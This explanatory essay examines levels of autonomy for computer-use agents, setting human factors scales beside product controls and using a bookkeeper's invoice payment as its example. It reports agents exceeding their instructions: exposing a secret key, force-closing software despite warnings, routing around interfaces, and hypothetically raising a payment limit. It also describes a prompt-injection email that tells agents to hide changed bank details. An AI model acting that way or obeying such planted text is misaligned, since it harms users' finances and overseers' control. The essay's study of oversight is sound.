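# Levels of autonomy for computer-use agents and what human factors research predicts about them

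## What computer-use agents do and how users control them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads a screen or web page and acts through the mouse, keyboard, browser commands or code to complete a task for a person. These agents browse the web, manage files and operate desktop programs. Commercial examples in 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, and open-source examples include OpenClaw. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model it released in September 2026, lists work on online forms, customer records and calendars among the tasks the model can take over.

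A computer-use agent works inside its user's accounts and files, so a mistake can cost money or expose private data. Its developers have to decide how much it may do without asking the user. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined the same decision in aircraft, control rooms and cars since the 1970s.

### The loop

An agent repeats a short cycle, which OpenAI's developer guide to computer use shows in sample code. A program sends the user's request to the model. The model replies with an action, such as a left click at a certain point on the screen, and the program carries it out in a browser or on an isolated desktop. The program returns the result, usually with a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next action. The cycle continues until the model replies with a message to the user instead of an action, or until it reaches a limit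 (20 replies in the sample). Some agents read a web page's text and buttons directly instead of using screenshots.

The model never operates the computer directly. Ordinary software carries out the actions it requests and can refuse them. In one of OpenAI's samples, this software accepts only screenshots and left clicks on a single control. In another, it lets the model enter only one particular name on a form. Much of a user's control over an agent comes from this software, because the same model has more or less freedom depending on which actions need the user's approval.

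The screen can change between an agent's screenshot and its click. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 108 long, automatically scored desktop and web tasks, describes an agent that tried to close a pop-up drifting across a travel site. The agent read the screenshot correctly but clicked where the close button had been, so it missed. The page can also move while a click awaits approval, so OpenAI's sample code checks the click's position again afterward.

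A task is the whole job that a user gives the agent, and it can take hundreds of actions, each a single click or keystroke. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions for each, compared with about 30 on the first version of the benchmark. An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one action can still fail at a long task, because small error rates add up. If each of 318 actions has a 99.9% chance of being right, and the agent never corrects a mistake, it will complete the whole task correctly about 73% of the time. At 99% per action, the figure is 4%. This calculation is crude, since agents do correct some mistakes and many stray clicks do no harm.

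What counts as one action also varies. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write short scripts instead of sending separate clicks, and one script can contain several actions, with loops and conditions. In the *OSWorld 2.0* setting that allowed several actions per turn, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 482 actions in 103 turns. A person who approved every turn would have approved four or five actions at a time, on average.

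An agent can take a correct action and still fail the task. For example, pressing the submit button is the right action once a payment form is filled in, but the button will also submit a form that has the wrong account number.

### Three modes of control

A bookkeeper at a small firm might type "Pay the March invoice from Alder Print." The agent or the bookkeeper then has to find the supplier's email, read the amount on the attached invoice ($1,840), open the bank's payment site, enter the payee's name and account number, and submit the payment.

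In suggestion-only mode, the agent proposes what to do and the person carries it out. The agent searches the mailbox, reads the invoice and tells the bookkeeper that the firm owes Alder Print $1,840, with the account number and due date. The bookkeeper then opens the bank's site, enters the details and submits the payment herself. She can check the figures against the invoice, but this mode doesn't require it, so she may just copy them from the agent's message.

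In confirm-before-act mode, the agent prepares an action but carries it out only after the person approves. It does this through an approval prompt, which asks the person to allow or refuse one specific action. For example, after filling in the payment form, the agent might ask, "Submit a payment of $1,840 to Alder Print?" The designer chooses how often the agent asks. A strict version asks before every click and keystroke, which could mean dozens of prompts for this payment, while a looser one asks once, at the end. OpenAI's booking demo takes the looser approach. The agent fills in a fictional reservation, asks for approval before submitting it and then checks the saved fields. The user can watch the browser, take over, hand control back or stop the run. With a single prompt at the end, the agent has already done four of the five steps on its own, so if it misread the amount, the error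 is already in the form when the bookkeeper sees the prompt.

Under full autonomy, the agent acts without asking, and the person sees the work afterwards, if at all. The bookkeeper gets a message that the agent has paid the invoice. Some agents also provide a trace, a record of steps, reasons and screenshots, which she can read or ignore. She may first learn of an error from the bank statement or from a supplier who hasn't been paid.

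Products mix these modes. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can ask and continue with work that does not depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. A software rule can trigger an approval prompt every time the agent reaches a payment page, whatever the model's assessment, but the model asks a question only if it recognises that something is uncertain. An agent that has confidently misread an invoice will therefore not ask about it.

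Some products also use an automated reviewer, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions in the user's place. OpenAI's Codex has one called Auto-review. OpenAI also runs other classifiers that can halt a task they flag as unauthorised, and in ChatGPT and Codex the user may then have to review the halted action before work continues. Unless the reviewer blocks an action, the bookkeeper's experience is the same as under full autonomy.

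### How the payment can go wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* contains a task similar to the bookkeeper's. To file an expense claim, the agent has to read the company's guide, pull amounts from receipts, match them against email and bank records, and submit the claim through an old web portal. A new email arrives midway and changes the plan, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency in the evidence only by asking the user. Agents read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the claim, but the claim could still have wrong fields or missing documents. The agents that XLANG Lab examined most closely, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, could click and write code well enough. They had other problems, most of which could also arise with the bookkeeper's invoice.

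An agent can misread its instruction or forget part of it. In the same tests, agents dropped requirements that the user had stated explicitly, such as a file format or a naming rule. The risk grew with the length of the task, because agents had lost early details by the time they produced a result. For example, if the bookkeeper had also asked for the payment to come from the firm's second account, the agent might, forty clicks later, pay from the first.

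The agent may also fill a gap in the instruction with an unstated assumption. If Alder Print sent two invoices in March, one of them a correction, a careful assistant would ask which to pay. A wrong guess is hard to spot afterwards because the finished payment looks the same as a correct one. In a visa-paperwork task in *OSWorld 2.0*, the weaker agents submitted incomplete applications when they should have asked the user for the missing financial evidence.

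Misreading a page is a simpler error. For example, the agent mistakes the subtotal for the total, or picks the wrong payee named Alder from a saved list. The drifting pop-up also belongs in this category, although in that case the agent read the page correctly before it changed.

Agents also sometimes take actions the user didn't ask for. In XLANG Lab's tests, one agent uploaded a software project to a code-hosting site as instructed, but also exposed a secret access key in one of the project's files. Another met an unexpected message in the office program LibreOffice and repeatedly shut the program down, ignoring its warnings about document recovery. Obstacles seem to prompt such actions. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents went around the visible interface in about a third of tasks across the runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the bookkeeper's case, the bank might refuse the $1,840 payment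 because it exceeds a daily limit, and the agent might get the invoice paid by raising the limit or splitting the payment in two, neither of which she asked for.

The last kind of error requires an attacker. The model receives both the user's request and the text of a web page as input, and it can mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction. Planting such sentences is called prompt injection. They are sometimes hidden from people, for example as white letters on a white background. An email that appears to come from Alder Print might announce new bank details and tell assistants processing the invoice to leave the change out of their summary. Sending false bank details is an old fraud that also works on bookkeepers, but the added instruction works only on an agent, and it removes the one clue she might have had. OpenAI warns developers that page content can influence the model, and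 advises them to run agents in a fresh browser profile or an isolated desktop, limit network access, and keep passwords out of anything the model sees. These measures can't guarantee that the model will ignore planted text, but they limit the damage if it doesn't.

If an agent caught its own mistakes, the bookkeeper would have fewer to find. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents spent under 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing errors, and they sometimes noticed a problem but submitted the work anyway.

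### Capability in late 2026

Those tests date from June 2026, and newer models do much better. The best agent in them, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%, which gives credit for each correct part of a result. On a later version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives partial scores of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra, all on the subset of tasks that run without internet access. Some of the gain since June may come from the change of version and subset. OpenAI reports 72.6% for the same GPT-6 Astra on the offline tasks of an August release of OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and Fable 5.2 by 5.5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according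 to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). But Fable's result there leaves out nine tasks, and only about a third of the test's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software. The two companies' published OSWorld figures are partial scores, which are a poor guide to how many tasks an agent finished without a flaw. An average of 89% could mean that almost nine tasks in ten were perfect and the rest worthless, or that nearly every task had a small error. The difference matters for payments, because an agent that finds the email, reads the amount and opens the site but enters the wrong payee has done most of the steps correctly.

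A person supervising a computer-use agent sees good work most of the time and has to notice when it is occasionally bad. Pilots using autopilot, control room operators and drivers of partly automated cars have had that job for decades, which is the main reason to expect findings about them to apply here. The comparison is imperfect, because a pilot has trained for the role and has instruments built for it, while a bookkeeper using an agent may look up from other work after forty minutes to find a question on her screen.

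## Scales that describe how much a machine does

### Ten levels

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody could yet build a robot that would do such work alone, so they recommended giving operators modest help from a computer and leaving the planning and decisions to people. They also listed ten levels of automation, each describing how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps.

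Writers have since reworded the list several times. The table paraphrases the version now in common use, which the aviation safety website SKYbrary applies to tools for air traffic controllers.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Suggests many options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Suggests a shortlist or ranking | Chooses and acts |
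| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows it or not |
| 5 | Asks for approval, then acts | Allows or refuses |
| 6 | Announces an action, then takes it unless the person objects | Has a limited time to veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Learns by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it sees a reason to | May never learn |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person | Nothing |

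The versions differ most at the two ends. Designing Buildings, a construction reference site, reproduces a version in which the person at level 1 works out the task and then turns it over to the computer to carry out, so even the lowest level includes some automation. "Level 1" may therefore mean different things in different papers. At level 10 of the 1978 list, the computer also decides whether the job needs doing.

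A person can stop the machine at both level 5 and level 6, but level 6 protects her less when she isn't looking, because the machine acts if she does nothing. Suppose a program has prepared a payment and the bookkeeper is at lunch. At level 5 the payment waits for her approval, but at level 6 it goes out when the veto period ends, even if she hasn't seen it.

From level 7 upwards, the machine always acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told. The scale thus combines who decides and who is informed in a single list. Toshiyuki Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), points out that this combination left a gap. He and his colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the machine announces what it is about to do and then does it, with no chance of a veto. This suits emergencies in which there is no time for a veto but an unexplained action would confuse the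 operator.

Inagaki also notes that the ten levels cover choosing an action and carrying it out, but not the work that comes before, such as finding information and making sense of it. The levels also don't specify the task, so a thermostat and a bank payment system could both be at level 7. Miller (2005) writes in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* that Sheridan's levels describe the relationship between person and machine more than what either of them is doing.

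### A separate level for each stage

In 2000 Sheridan and two psychologists, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, extended the scale to cover the work it had left out. Their model divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can be highly automated at some stages and mostly manual at others.

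The levels mean something different at each stage. In gathering information, a machine with little automation might aim a sensor where the operator wants it. A more automated machine highlights the important items but leaves the rest in view, and an even more automated one filters the rest out. In analysis, a simple aid extends a trend, such as an aircraft's path over the next few minutes, while a more advanced one combines several measurements into a single warning. The ten levels above fit the third stage, choosing an action. For the fourth, the three authors gave the example of a photocopier, which can leave the sorting and stapling to its user or do them itself.

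Unlike the ten levels, this division shows how heavy automation early in a task can narrow a decision that formally belongs to a person. For example, a bookkeeper who approves every payment keeps the final decision, but if software has already filtered her invoices and hidden one as a duplicate, she can choose only among the invoices it left.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed a way to choose the levels. The designer first decides which stages to automate, and picks a provisional level for each. The primary test is what that level would do to the person's performance, and it has four parts:

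- mental workload, which automation may reduce or, if it is awkward to set up and monitor, increase;
- situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what is likely to happen next;
- complacency, or checking a usually reliable machine too little;
- loss of skill through lack of practice.

If the level fails this test, the designer changes it and tries again. This usually leaves a range of acceptable levels. The designer then narrows the range using secondary criteria, mainly the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

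Whether a machine's decisions are worth checking depends on both its reliability and the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a machine chooses wrongly once in 1,000 decisions. If a wrong choice costs $20, the expected loss is two cents per decision, and paying someone to check each one would cost more than it saved. If a wrong choice costs $20,000, the expected loss at the same error rate is $20 per decision, and a minute of checking is probably worthwhile, provided that the checker would notice the mistake.

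"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" recommends a good deal of automation for gathering and analysing information in future air traffic control, as long as it is reliable. It recommends highly automated decisions only where the risk is low. Where the risk is higher, the computer should at most suggest a preferred option to the controller. The paper makes an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond, when a machine may have to act by itself.

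The criteria identify what a designer should examine, but not how to weigh one effect against another. If a higher level cuts workload by a third but also weakens situation awareness, the designer still has to judge whether the gain is worth the loss. Four stages can also be too few. Miller treats them as a coarse grouping of specific tasks and prefers to break a job down further. In his example, an operator orders a drone to fly over a target and photograph it. The operator might require approval for the take-off, leave the flight entirely to the machine and accept only recommendations about the photograph.

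### Scales for operators and drivers

Mica Endsley and David Kaber, both human factors engineers, wrote their own ten-level scale for a different purpose. Designers had usually given each task either to a person or to a machine, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved. In an earlier paper, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley had classed several kinds of work as "out of the loop", meaning that the person no longer actively controls the process. Their examples include monitoring a machine and accepting or rejecting its actions, so by their account a person who approves each step may still be out of the loop.

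Their scale has four roles: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. At each level, a person, a computer or both fill each role. At the level they call batch processing, the person devises and selects the actions and the computer carries them out. Under decision support, the computer also offers options, but the person can ignore them and think of another. Under supervisory control, the computer generates options, selects one and carries it out while the person watches and intervenes if necessary.

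Each of the four roles can be filled in three ways, which gives 81 combinations, and the scale names ten of them. Their order is open to question. At level 6, blended decision making, the computer may select an option and carry it out with the person's consent, but the person can substitute a different plan. At level 7, which Endsley and Kaber call a rigid system, the person makes the selection but must choose from the computer's list. The person loses one kind of control and gains another, so calling level 7 "more automated" than level 6 is a matter of judgement. The scale shows clearly who contributes to a decision, but it doesn't cover how long the person has to veto an action or what the machine reports afterwards.

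According to a 2020 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Endsley's numbering was an ordering to help designers think about how to divide the work, and was never meant to encourage them to aim for the top. The much better-known levels for cars are criticised in the same article for implying that progress means more autonomy.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published those levels in 2014 as standard J3016, and the US road safety regulator adopted them. The standard has six:

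- **Level 0:** the driver does all the driving, though warnings or brief emergency interventions may help.
- **Level 1:** the car controls either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the car controls both, while the driver watches the road.
- **Level 3:** the car also watches the road, but the driver must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the car needs nobody to take over, as long as it stays within the conditions its makers designed it for.
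- **Level 5:** the car can drive wherever and whenever a human driver reasonably could.

The standard calls those conditions the operational design domain. One example is a mapped set of city streets in dry weather. Neither of the older scales has an equivalent. The addition is useful because a machine that works well in one setting may work very badly in another.

J3016's levels differ in who steers, who watches and who takes over when something goes wrong. They largely leave out whether the machine suggests an action or asks for approval, which distinguishes the middle levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Some cars propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it, while others change lanes by themselves as the driver watches, yet both kinds can be Level 2. Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the standard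 also leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the driving.

The magazine article's complaint about progress applies more to how people use the levels than to the standard itself, since SAE described the levels as descriptive and said they do not imply an order in which systems will reach the market. But people tend to read a numbered list that ends in "full automation" as a ladder. The article also objects that the levels treat automated driving as a machine replacing a driver, which narrows public debate to liability for the car and leaves out wider choices about transport.

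### The dispute over levels

Official bodies adopted the scales well before researchers had settled whether they worked. The US Federal Aviation Administration included a table of levels in the *Automation* chapter (2003) of its human factors design standard. The American military paid for many studies, and a review of those studies produced the most prominent rejection of the scales.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), written by a task force advising the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. Its best argument is that a system can be at several levels at once. A drone may hold its altitude without help while a person decides where to point the camera, and the division of work may change again when the drone comes in to land, so no single level describes the drone accurately. The task force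 also thought that treating the levels as a roadmap for development had drawn attention away from the people working with the machine, and had led to designs with particular automatic functions but little ability to cope with surprises.

The argument about simultaneous levels is decisive against giving a whole machine one number. It has less force against the four-stage model, which already lets the level vary within a system, although that model doesn't track changes from one phase of a mission to the next. The task force proposed replacing levels with a framework in which designers examine which functions people at each rank of command share with the computer, how that division changes during a mission, and which trade-offs the design makes, such as between doing very well in familiar situations and holding up in unfamiliar ones. It offered this framework as a starting point for the department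 to refine. The framework makes designers consider choices they might otherwise make by accident, but it is a set of questions and doesn't include recommended settings.

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues took up the board's criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They argued that autonomy includes at least two qualities, self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control), and so isn't a single quantity. A machine has either quality only for certain tasks in certain circumstances. They also argued that automating one piece of human work changes the rest. People have new work to do, such as coordinating with the machine and understanding what it is doing, and a more capable machine may need more coordination. This objection goes further than the board's, because a designer who gives every function its own level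 has still only divided up the work, and hasn't considered how the person and the machine will coordinate.

Kaber answered the critics in 2018, in a journal article that opened a special issue on the subject, and conceded a lot. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he listed among the criticisms that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and may not address the right design question. He also accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results. Jamieson and Skraaning report that he argued for keeping levels because they are handy and because researchers have nothing better to give designers, who can't postpone their decisions until there is a better theory.

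He blamed the inconsistency partly on categories that were too coarse. Two experiments on nominally the same level may have given their participants quite different jobs, which would explain the different results. He proposed describing how people actually respond at various levels and building more detailed scales from those descriptions, and he repeated the proposal in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019). As an example, he reworked SAE's Level 3 to give the person more to do in navigating, watching the surroundings and monitoring the system.

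Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had spent years studying operators in realistic simulators of complex plants, replied in the same issue that the concept itself was probably at fault. Their strongest evidence concerns whether the level of automation predicts performance. A 2014 meta-analysis had found that it had regular effects, but only four of the 18 studies used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four, added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, and found no correlation in 12 of the 15 comparisons. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their method counted a difference only if it was statistically significant, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Their analysis does show that the regular pattern came mostly from students doing simple tasks, which is a poor basis for designing a control room.

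They also had evidence from people who had tried to use levels at work. A US aviation working group found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that don't fit a single order from less to more automated, so the airlines let them choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger said a technical group had discussed levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody did.

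Kaber's supporters could reply that the airlines rejected a single scale, and that a separate scale for each feature would have served them better. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this reply. They argued that with enough separate scales, a theory ends up describing each situation as a unique case. It becomes more accurate but stops yielding the general predictions that levels were meant to provide. They also argued that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a theory that predicts badly.

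Other contributors took positions between these two. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the framework he had helped create and argued that adjusting it could address some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan was less hopeful about his own invention. In remarks quoted by EE World, he doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience and trial and error. John Lee, another human factors researcher, thought designers would gain more from looking at a system in several ways than from refining the question of "who does what". *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* draws on Lee to contrast that question with the question of how people and automation should work together.

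The critics have the stronger argument about prediction in complex work, where a designer can't tell from a level alone how well a trained operator will perform. But much of their criticism doesn't apply to using levels to describe what a machine does. "The machine submits a payment only after a person approves it" is a clear, checkable statement about one action, even if no one can predict how carefully the person will review the payment.

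### Three meanings of autonomy

Some of the disagreement arises because "autonomy" can mean what a machine is able to do, what it is allowed to do without asking, or how little people supervise it.

Capability is the first of these, and it is close to what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency. In Miller's example of a travel assistant, "Get me to LAX on Monday" requires more capability than an instruction that specifies the flight, the booking site and the need for a hotel, because the assistant has to work out those details. Capability always depends on the task and the setting, which is why SAE's concept of an operational design domain is valuable.

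Whoever is in charge decides what a machine is permitted to do. The Defense Science Board adopted this sense in a 2016 study, which defines autonomy as resulting from "the delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", as quoted by Cougaar Software, a defence contractor. Permission can also be broader or narrower. Miller's assistant might be free to spend $5,000 of the company's money, or might need approval for anything above $100, and scales that rank only how the assistant asks would put both at the same level. Whoever is in charge can change the limit quickly, without making the assistant any better at booking travel.

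Supervision concerns whether a person follows the work and can step in. Miller separates two arrangements that both let a machine act without approval. Under "override", the person receives information in time to intervene. Under "inform", the machine has to report what it did, but the person cannot stop it. The difference between SAE's Levels 2 and 3 is also largely about supervision. The car may steer and brake in the same way at both levels, but the driver has to watch the road at Level 2 and the car does so at Level 3. The 2012 task force held that people supervise every autonomous system at some level.

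Permission, supervision and capability can vary separately. A learner driver has limited capability and is closely supervised by an instructor, but can make each turn without asking. An experienced accountant is highly capable but has little permission if the firm requires a second signature on every cheque. Full autonomy, as a mode of control for a computer-use agent, combines broad permission with little or no supervision during the work. It does not imply capability, since a user can switch it on for an agent that misreads one invoice in ten.

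## Placing browser and desktop agents on these scales

### Five roles for the user

Sheridan, Endsley and SAE had vehicles, control rooms and other machinery in mind when they wrote their scales. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, wrote one for AI agents and named each of its five levels after the user's role:

- **Level 1, operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. It may suggest an action but doesn't take it until the user agrees.
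- **Level 2, collaborator:** the user and the agent plan together, divide up the work and do their parts in parallel. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant:** the agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise along the way. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
- **Level 4, approver:** the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can list in advance which actions need approval.
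- **Level 5, observer:** the agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity log and switch it off, but can't redirect it.

These level numbers don't match Sheridan and Verplank's, so the role names are safer to use. The names can still be confusing, because Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, at the collaborator level rather than the operator level.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user, and argues that developers can choose it separately from the agent's capability. The paper illustrates this by describing one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is a consultant, the agent may ask what the final report should be like, but when the user is an approver,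 it picks a casual, bulleted format and asks only for confirmation.

The argument is convincing for lowering autonomy, because developers can make any capable agent ask more often. They can also let a weak agent work alone, but Feng and colleagues suggest this only for simple, well-defined tasks. On harder tasks, letting a weak agent work without asking mostly leads to more mistakes.

The proposed test of autonomy also depends on the agent's capability. In an "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a user helps a little more in each new round until it succeeds, and the least help it needed determines its level. An agent that pays invoices without asking anyone but misreads one in ten could fail the first round and so miss the observer level, even though its user has no chance to stop a wrong payment. The five roles therefore work better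 as descriptions of permission and supervision than as test results.

The roles overlap with the three modes of control but don't match them exactly. The approver role is close to confirm-before-act mode, and the operator role is close to suggestion-only mode, although an operator can also tell the agent to act. The observer role is narrower than full autonomy, since many agents that act without asking still let the user interrupt and give new instructions. The roles also barely cover vetoes and reports, which separate levels 6 to 9 of the older list.

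### Controls in four products

OpenAI released Operator as a research preview in January 2025. It has since replaced Operator, moving its abilities into the broader ChatGPT agent and planning to phase out the original, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. ChatGPT agent kept the same basic arrangement. It asks before taking consequential actions, and the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*.

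OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company chose Operator's rules by sorting tasks and actions according to how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator could search for shoes freely, but it was supposed to ask before buying them, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI trained it to refuse banking transactions and stock trades.

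On some sites, such as email services, Operator ran in "watch mode", which paused it when the user became inactive or moved to another page. This resembles SAE Level 2, where the driver must keep watching the road. Watch mode could detect that a user had left, but a user who stayed on the page might still not have been paying attention. A separate monitor paused the agent when it detected a possible prompt injection on the screen.

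Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. With the safeguards, on a set of 607 test tasks, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when its rules required it. OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for the version it released that May, and 100% for the financial transactions in the set. When the agent didn't ask, it acted at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's list, although its rules put the action at level 5. If a confirmation prompt depends on the model recognising that it should ask, the agent will usually, but not always, work at the level set by the product's rules.

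Codex users grant permission for whole apps. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to the feature on Mac computers, says that Codex asks before it uses an app, and that the user can choose "Always allow" to skip the question in future tasks. The user can withdraw this permission in the settings. Codex may also ask before sensitive or disruptive actions.

Granting permission by app is coarse. Permission to use the bookkeeper's browser covers her bank as well as the weather forecast, and Codex can act on pages where she has already signed in. OpenAI advises users to stay present when a task involves payments or passwords, but users have to follow that advice themselves. Other limits are built into the feature. Codex can't operate terminal programs, which run typed commands, or its own app, because that might bypass its security rules. It also can't approve the computer's security and privacy prompts.

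Magentic-UI, an experimental interface from Microsoft Research, lets the user intervene earlier in the task. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), the user can edit the agent's plan before work begins, take over the browser at any point, and approve or refuse irreversible actions. Someone buying museum tickets could change the plan to use the museum's own website, do some of the clicking if the agent struggles, and approve the payment. The interface also shows a trace and can run several tasks at once.

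OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, are agents that keep working when the user is away. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can delegate work to subagents (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A dot can suggest next steps or complete them, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). When it has no assigned work, it uses read-only tools to look through the user's connected apps for ways to help. The user sets goals and defines what the dot may do on its own, partly through a feature called Custom Rules, described in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

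Since November, some American users have also been able to let a dot buy things through ChatGPT Wallet. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (OpenAI, *Mga note ng pag-release* [release notes, Filipino edition], 2026). The payment network issues a substitute card number for the purchase only after the user authorises it (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). A dot using Wallet therefore has no card number to pay with until the user approves, whereas with Operator, approval depended on the agent asking for it.

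The grid below combines the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens with ranges of levels from the ten-level list. Outside the third stage, the numbers are approximate. A product appears in several places because its controls apply to different parts of a task.

| Who has the say | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person does it (level 1) | – | – | – | Browser takeover in Operator and Magentic-UI; bank transfers, which Operator refused |
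| Agent proposes, person decides (levels 2–4) | – | – | Plan editing in Magentic-UI | – |
| Agent waits for approval (level 5) | Codex's request to use an app | – | – | Purchases and emails in Operator; irreversible actions in Magentic-UI; dots' purchases through Wallet |
| Agent acts while the person watches (closest to level 6) | Operator's watch mode on email sites | – | – | Operator's watch mode on email sites |
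| Agent acts without asking (levels 7–10) | Dots' background research; Codex in an "Always allow" app | All four products | Dots' search for ways to help | Routine clicks in all four products |

The analysis column has an entry only in the bottom row. These controls govern which apps an agent may open and which actions it may take, but none makes the agent check its interpretation of a page with the user before relying on it. Feng and colleagues' consultant role comes closest to this kind of check, since the agent in their example checks its references with the user as it works.

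### The invoice on the grid

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent asks her only before paying and keeps a trace she can open. When she tells it to pay Alder Print's March invoice, it works at two levels of autonomy, doing nearly all the work at the higher one.

| Step | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox and open an email from Alder Print | Gathering information | 8 |
| Read the total as $1,840 and conclude that the firm still owes it | Analysing it | 8 |
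| Decide to pay the full amount today from the main account | Choosing an action | 8 |
| Enter the payee, account number and amount | Carrying it out | 8 |
| Submit the payment | Carrying it out | 5 |

Calling this a "level 5 agent" describes only the last click. By then, the agent has already gathered the information, interpreted it and chosen what to do.

Formally, the prompt also covers the agent's choice, because the bookkeeper rejects that choice if she refuses the payment. This protects her against an amount or payee she knows to be wrong, but she sees only the option the agent selected. If Alder Print sent a corrected invoice a week later and the agent opened only the first one, "Submit a payment of $1,840 to Alder Print?" gives no sign that the second exists. To find it, she would have to search the mailbox herself, which repeats the work she delegated. Wallet's prompt has more detail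 but a similar limit. Its list of items and total can reveal a wrong purchase, but not a better one that the agent overlooked.

Other products would give her control at different points. In Magentic-UI, she could add "check for a corrected invoice" to the plan before the agent opened any email, which would improve the search and the analysis as well as the payment. Codex would ask before using her mail program and her browser, unless she had chosen "Always allow" for them. She could therefore control which programs it used, but not what it concluded from the information it found there. Operator was meant to refuse the bank payment, so she would have to make it herself.

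A website's owner may also limit an agent's autonomy. Constantin reports that JPMorgan and Schwab are blocking AI agents and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site. On such sites the last step stays at level 1, whatever the agent's maker has decided. The older scales don't account for limits imposed by a third party.

Before any of these steps, dots also decide whether there is a job to do. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's launch post in which an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Level 10 is the only level in Sheridan and Verplank's original list at which the computer decides whether a job needs doing, but this dot then waited for approval, as at level 5. Noticing the job and sending the invoice are different parts of the work, so one number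 can't describe the dot's autonomy in both.

### Permissions, plans and second models

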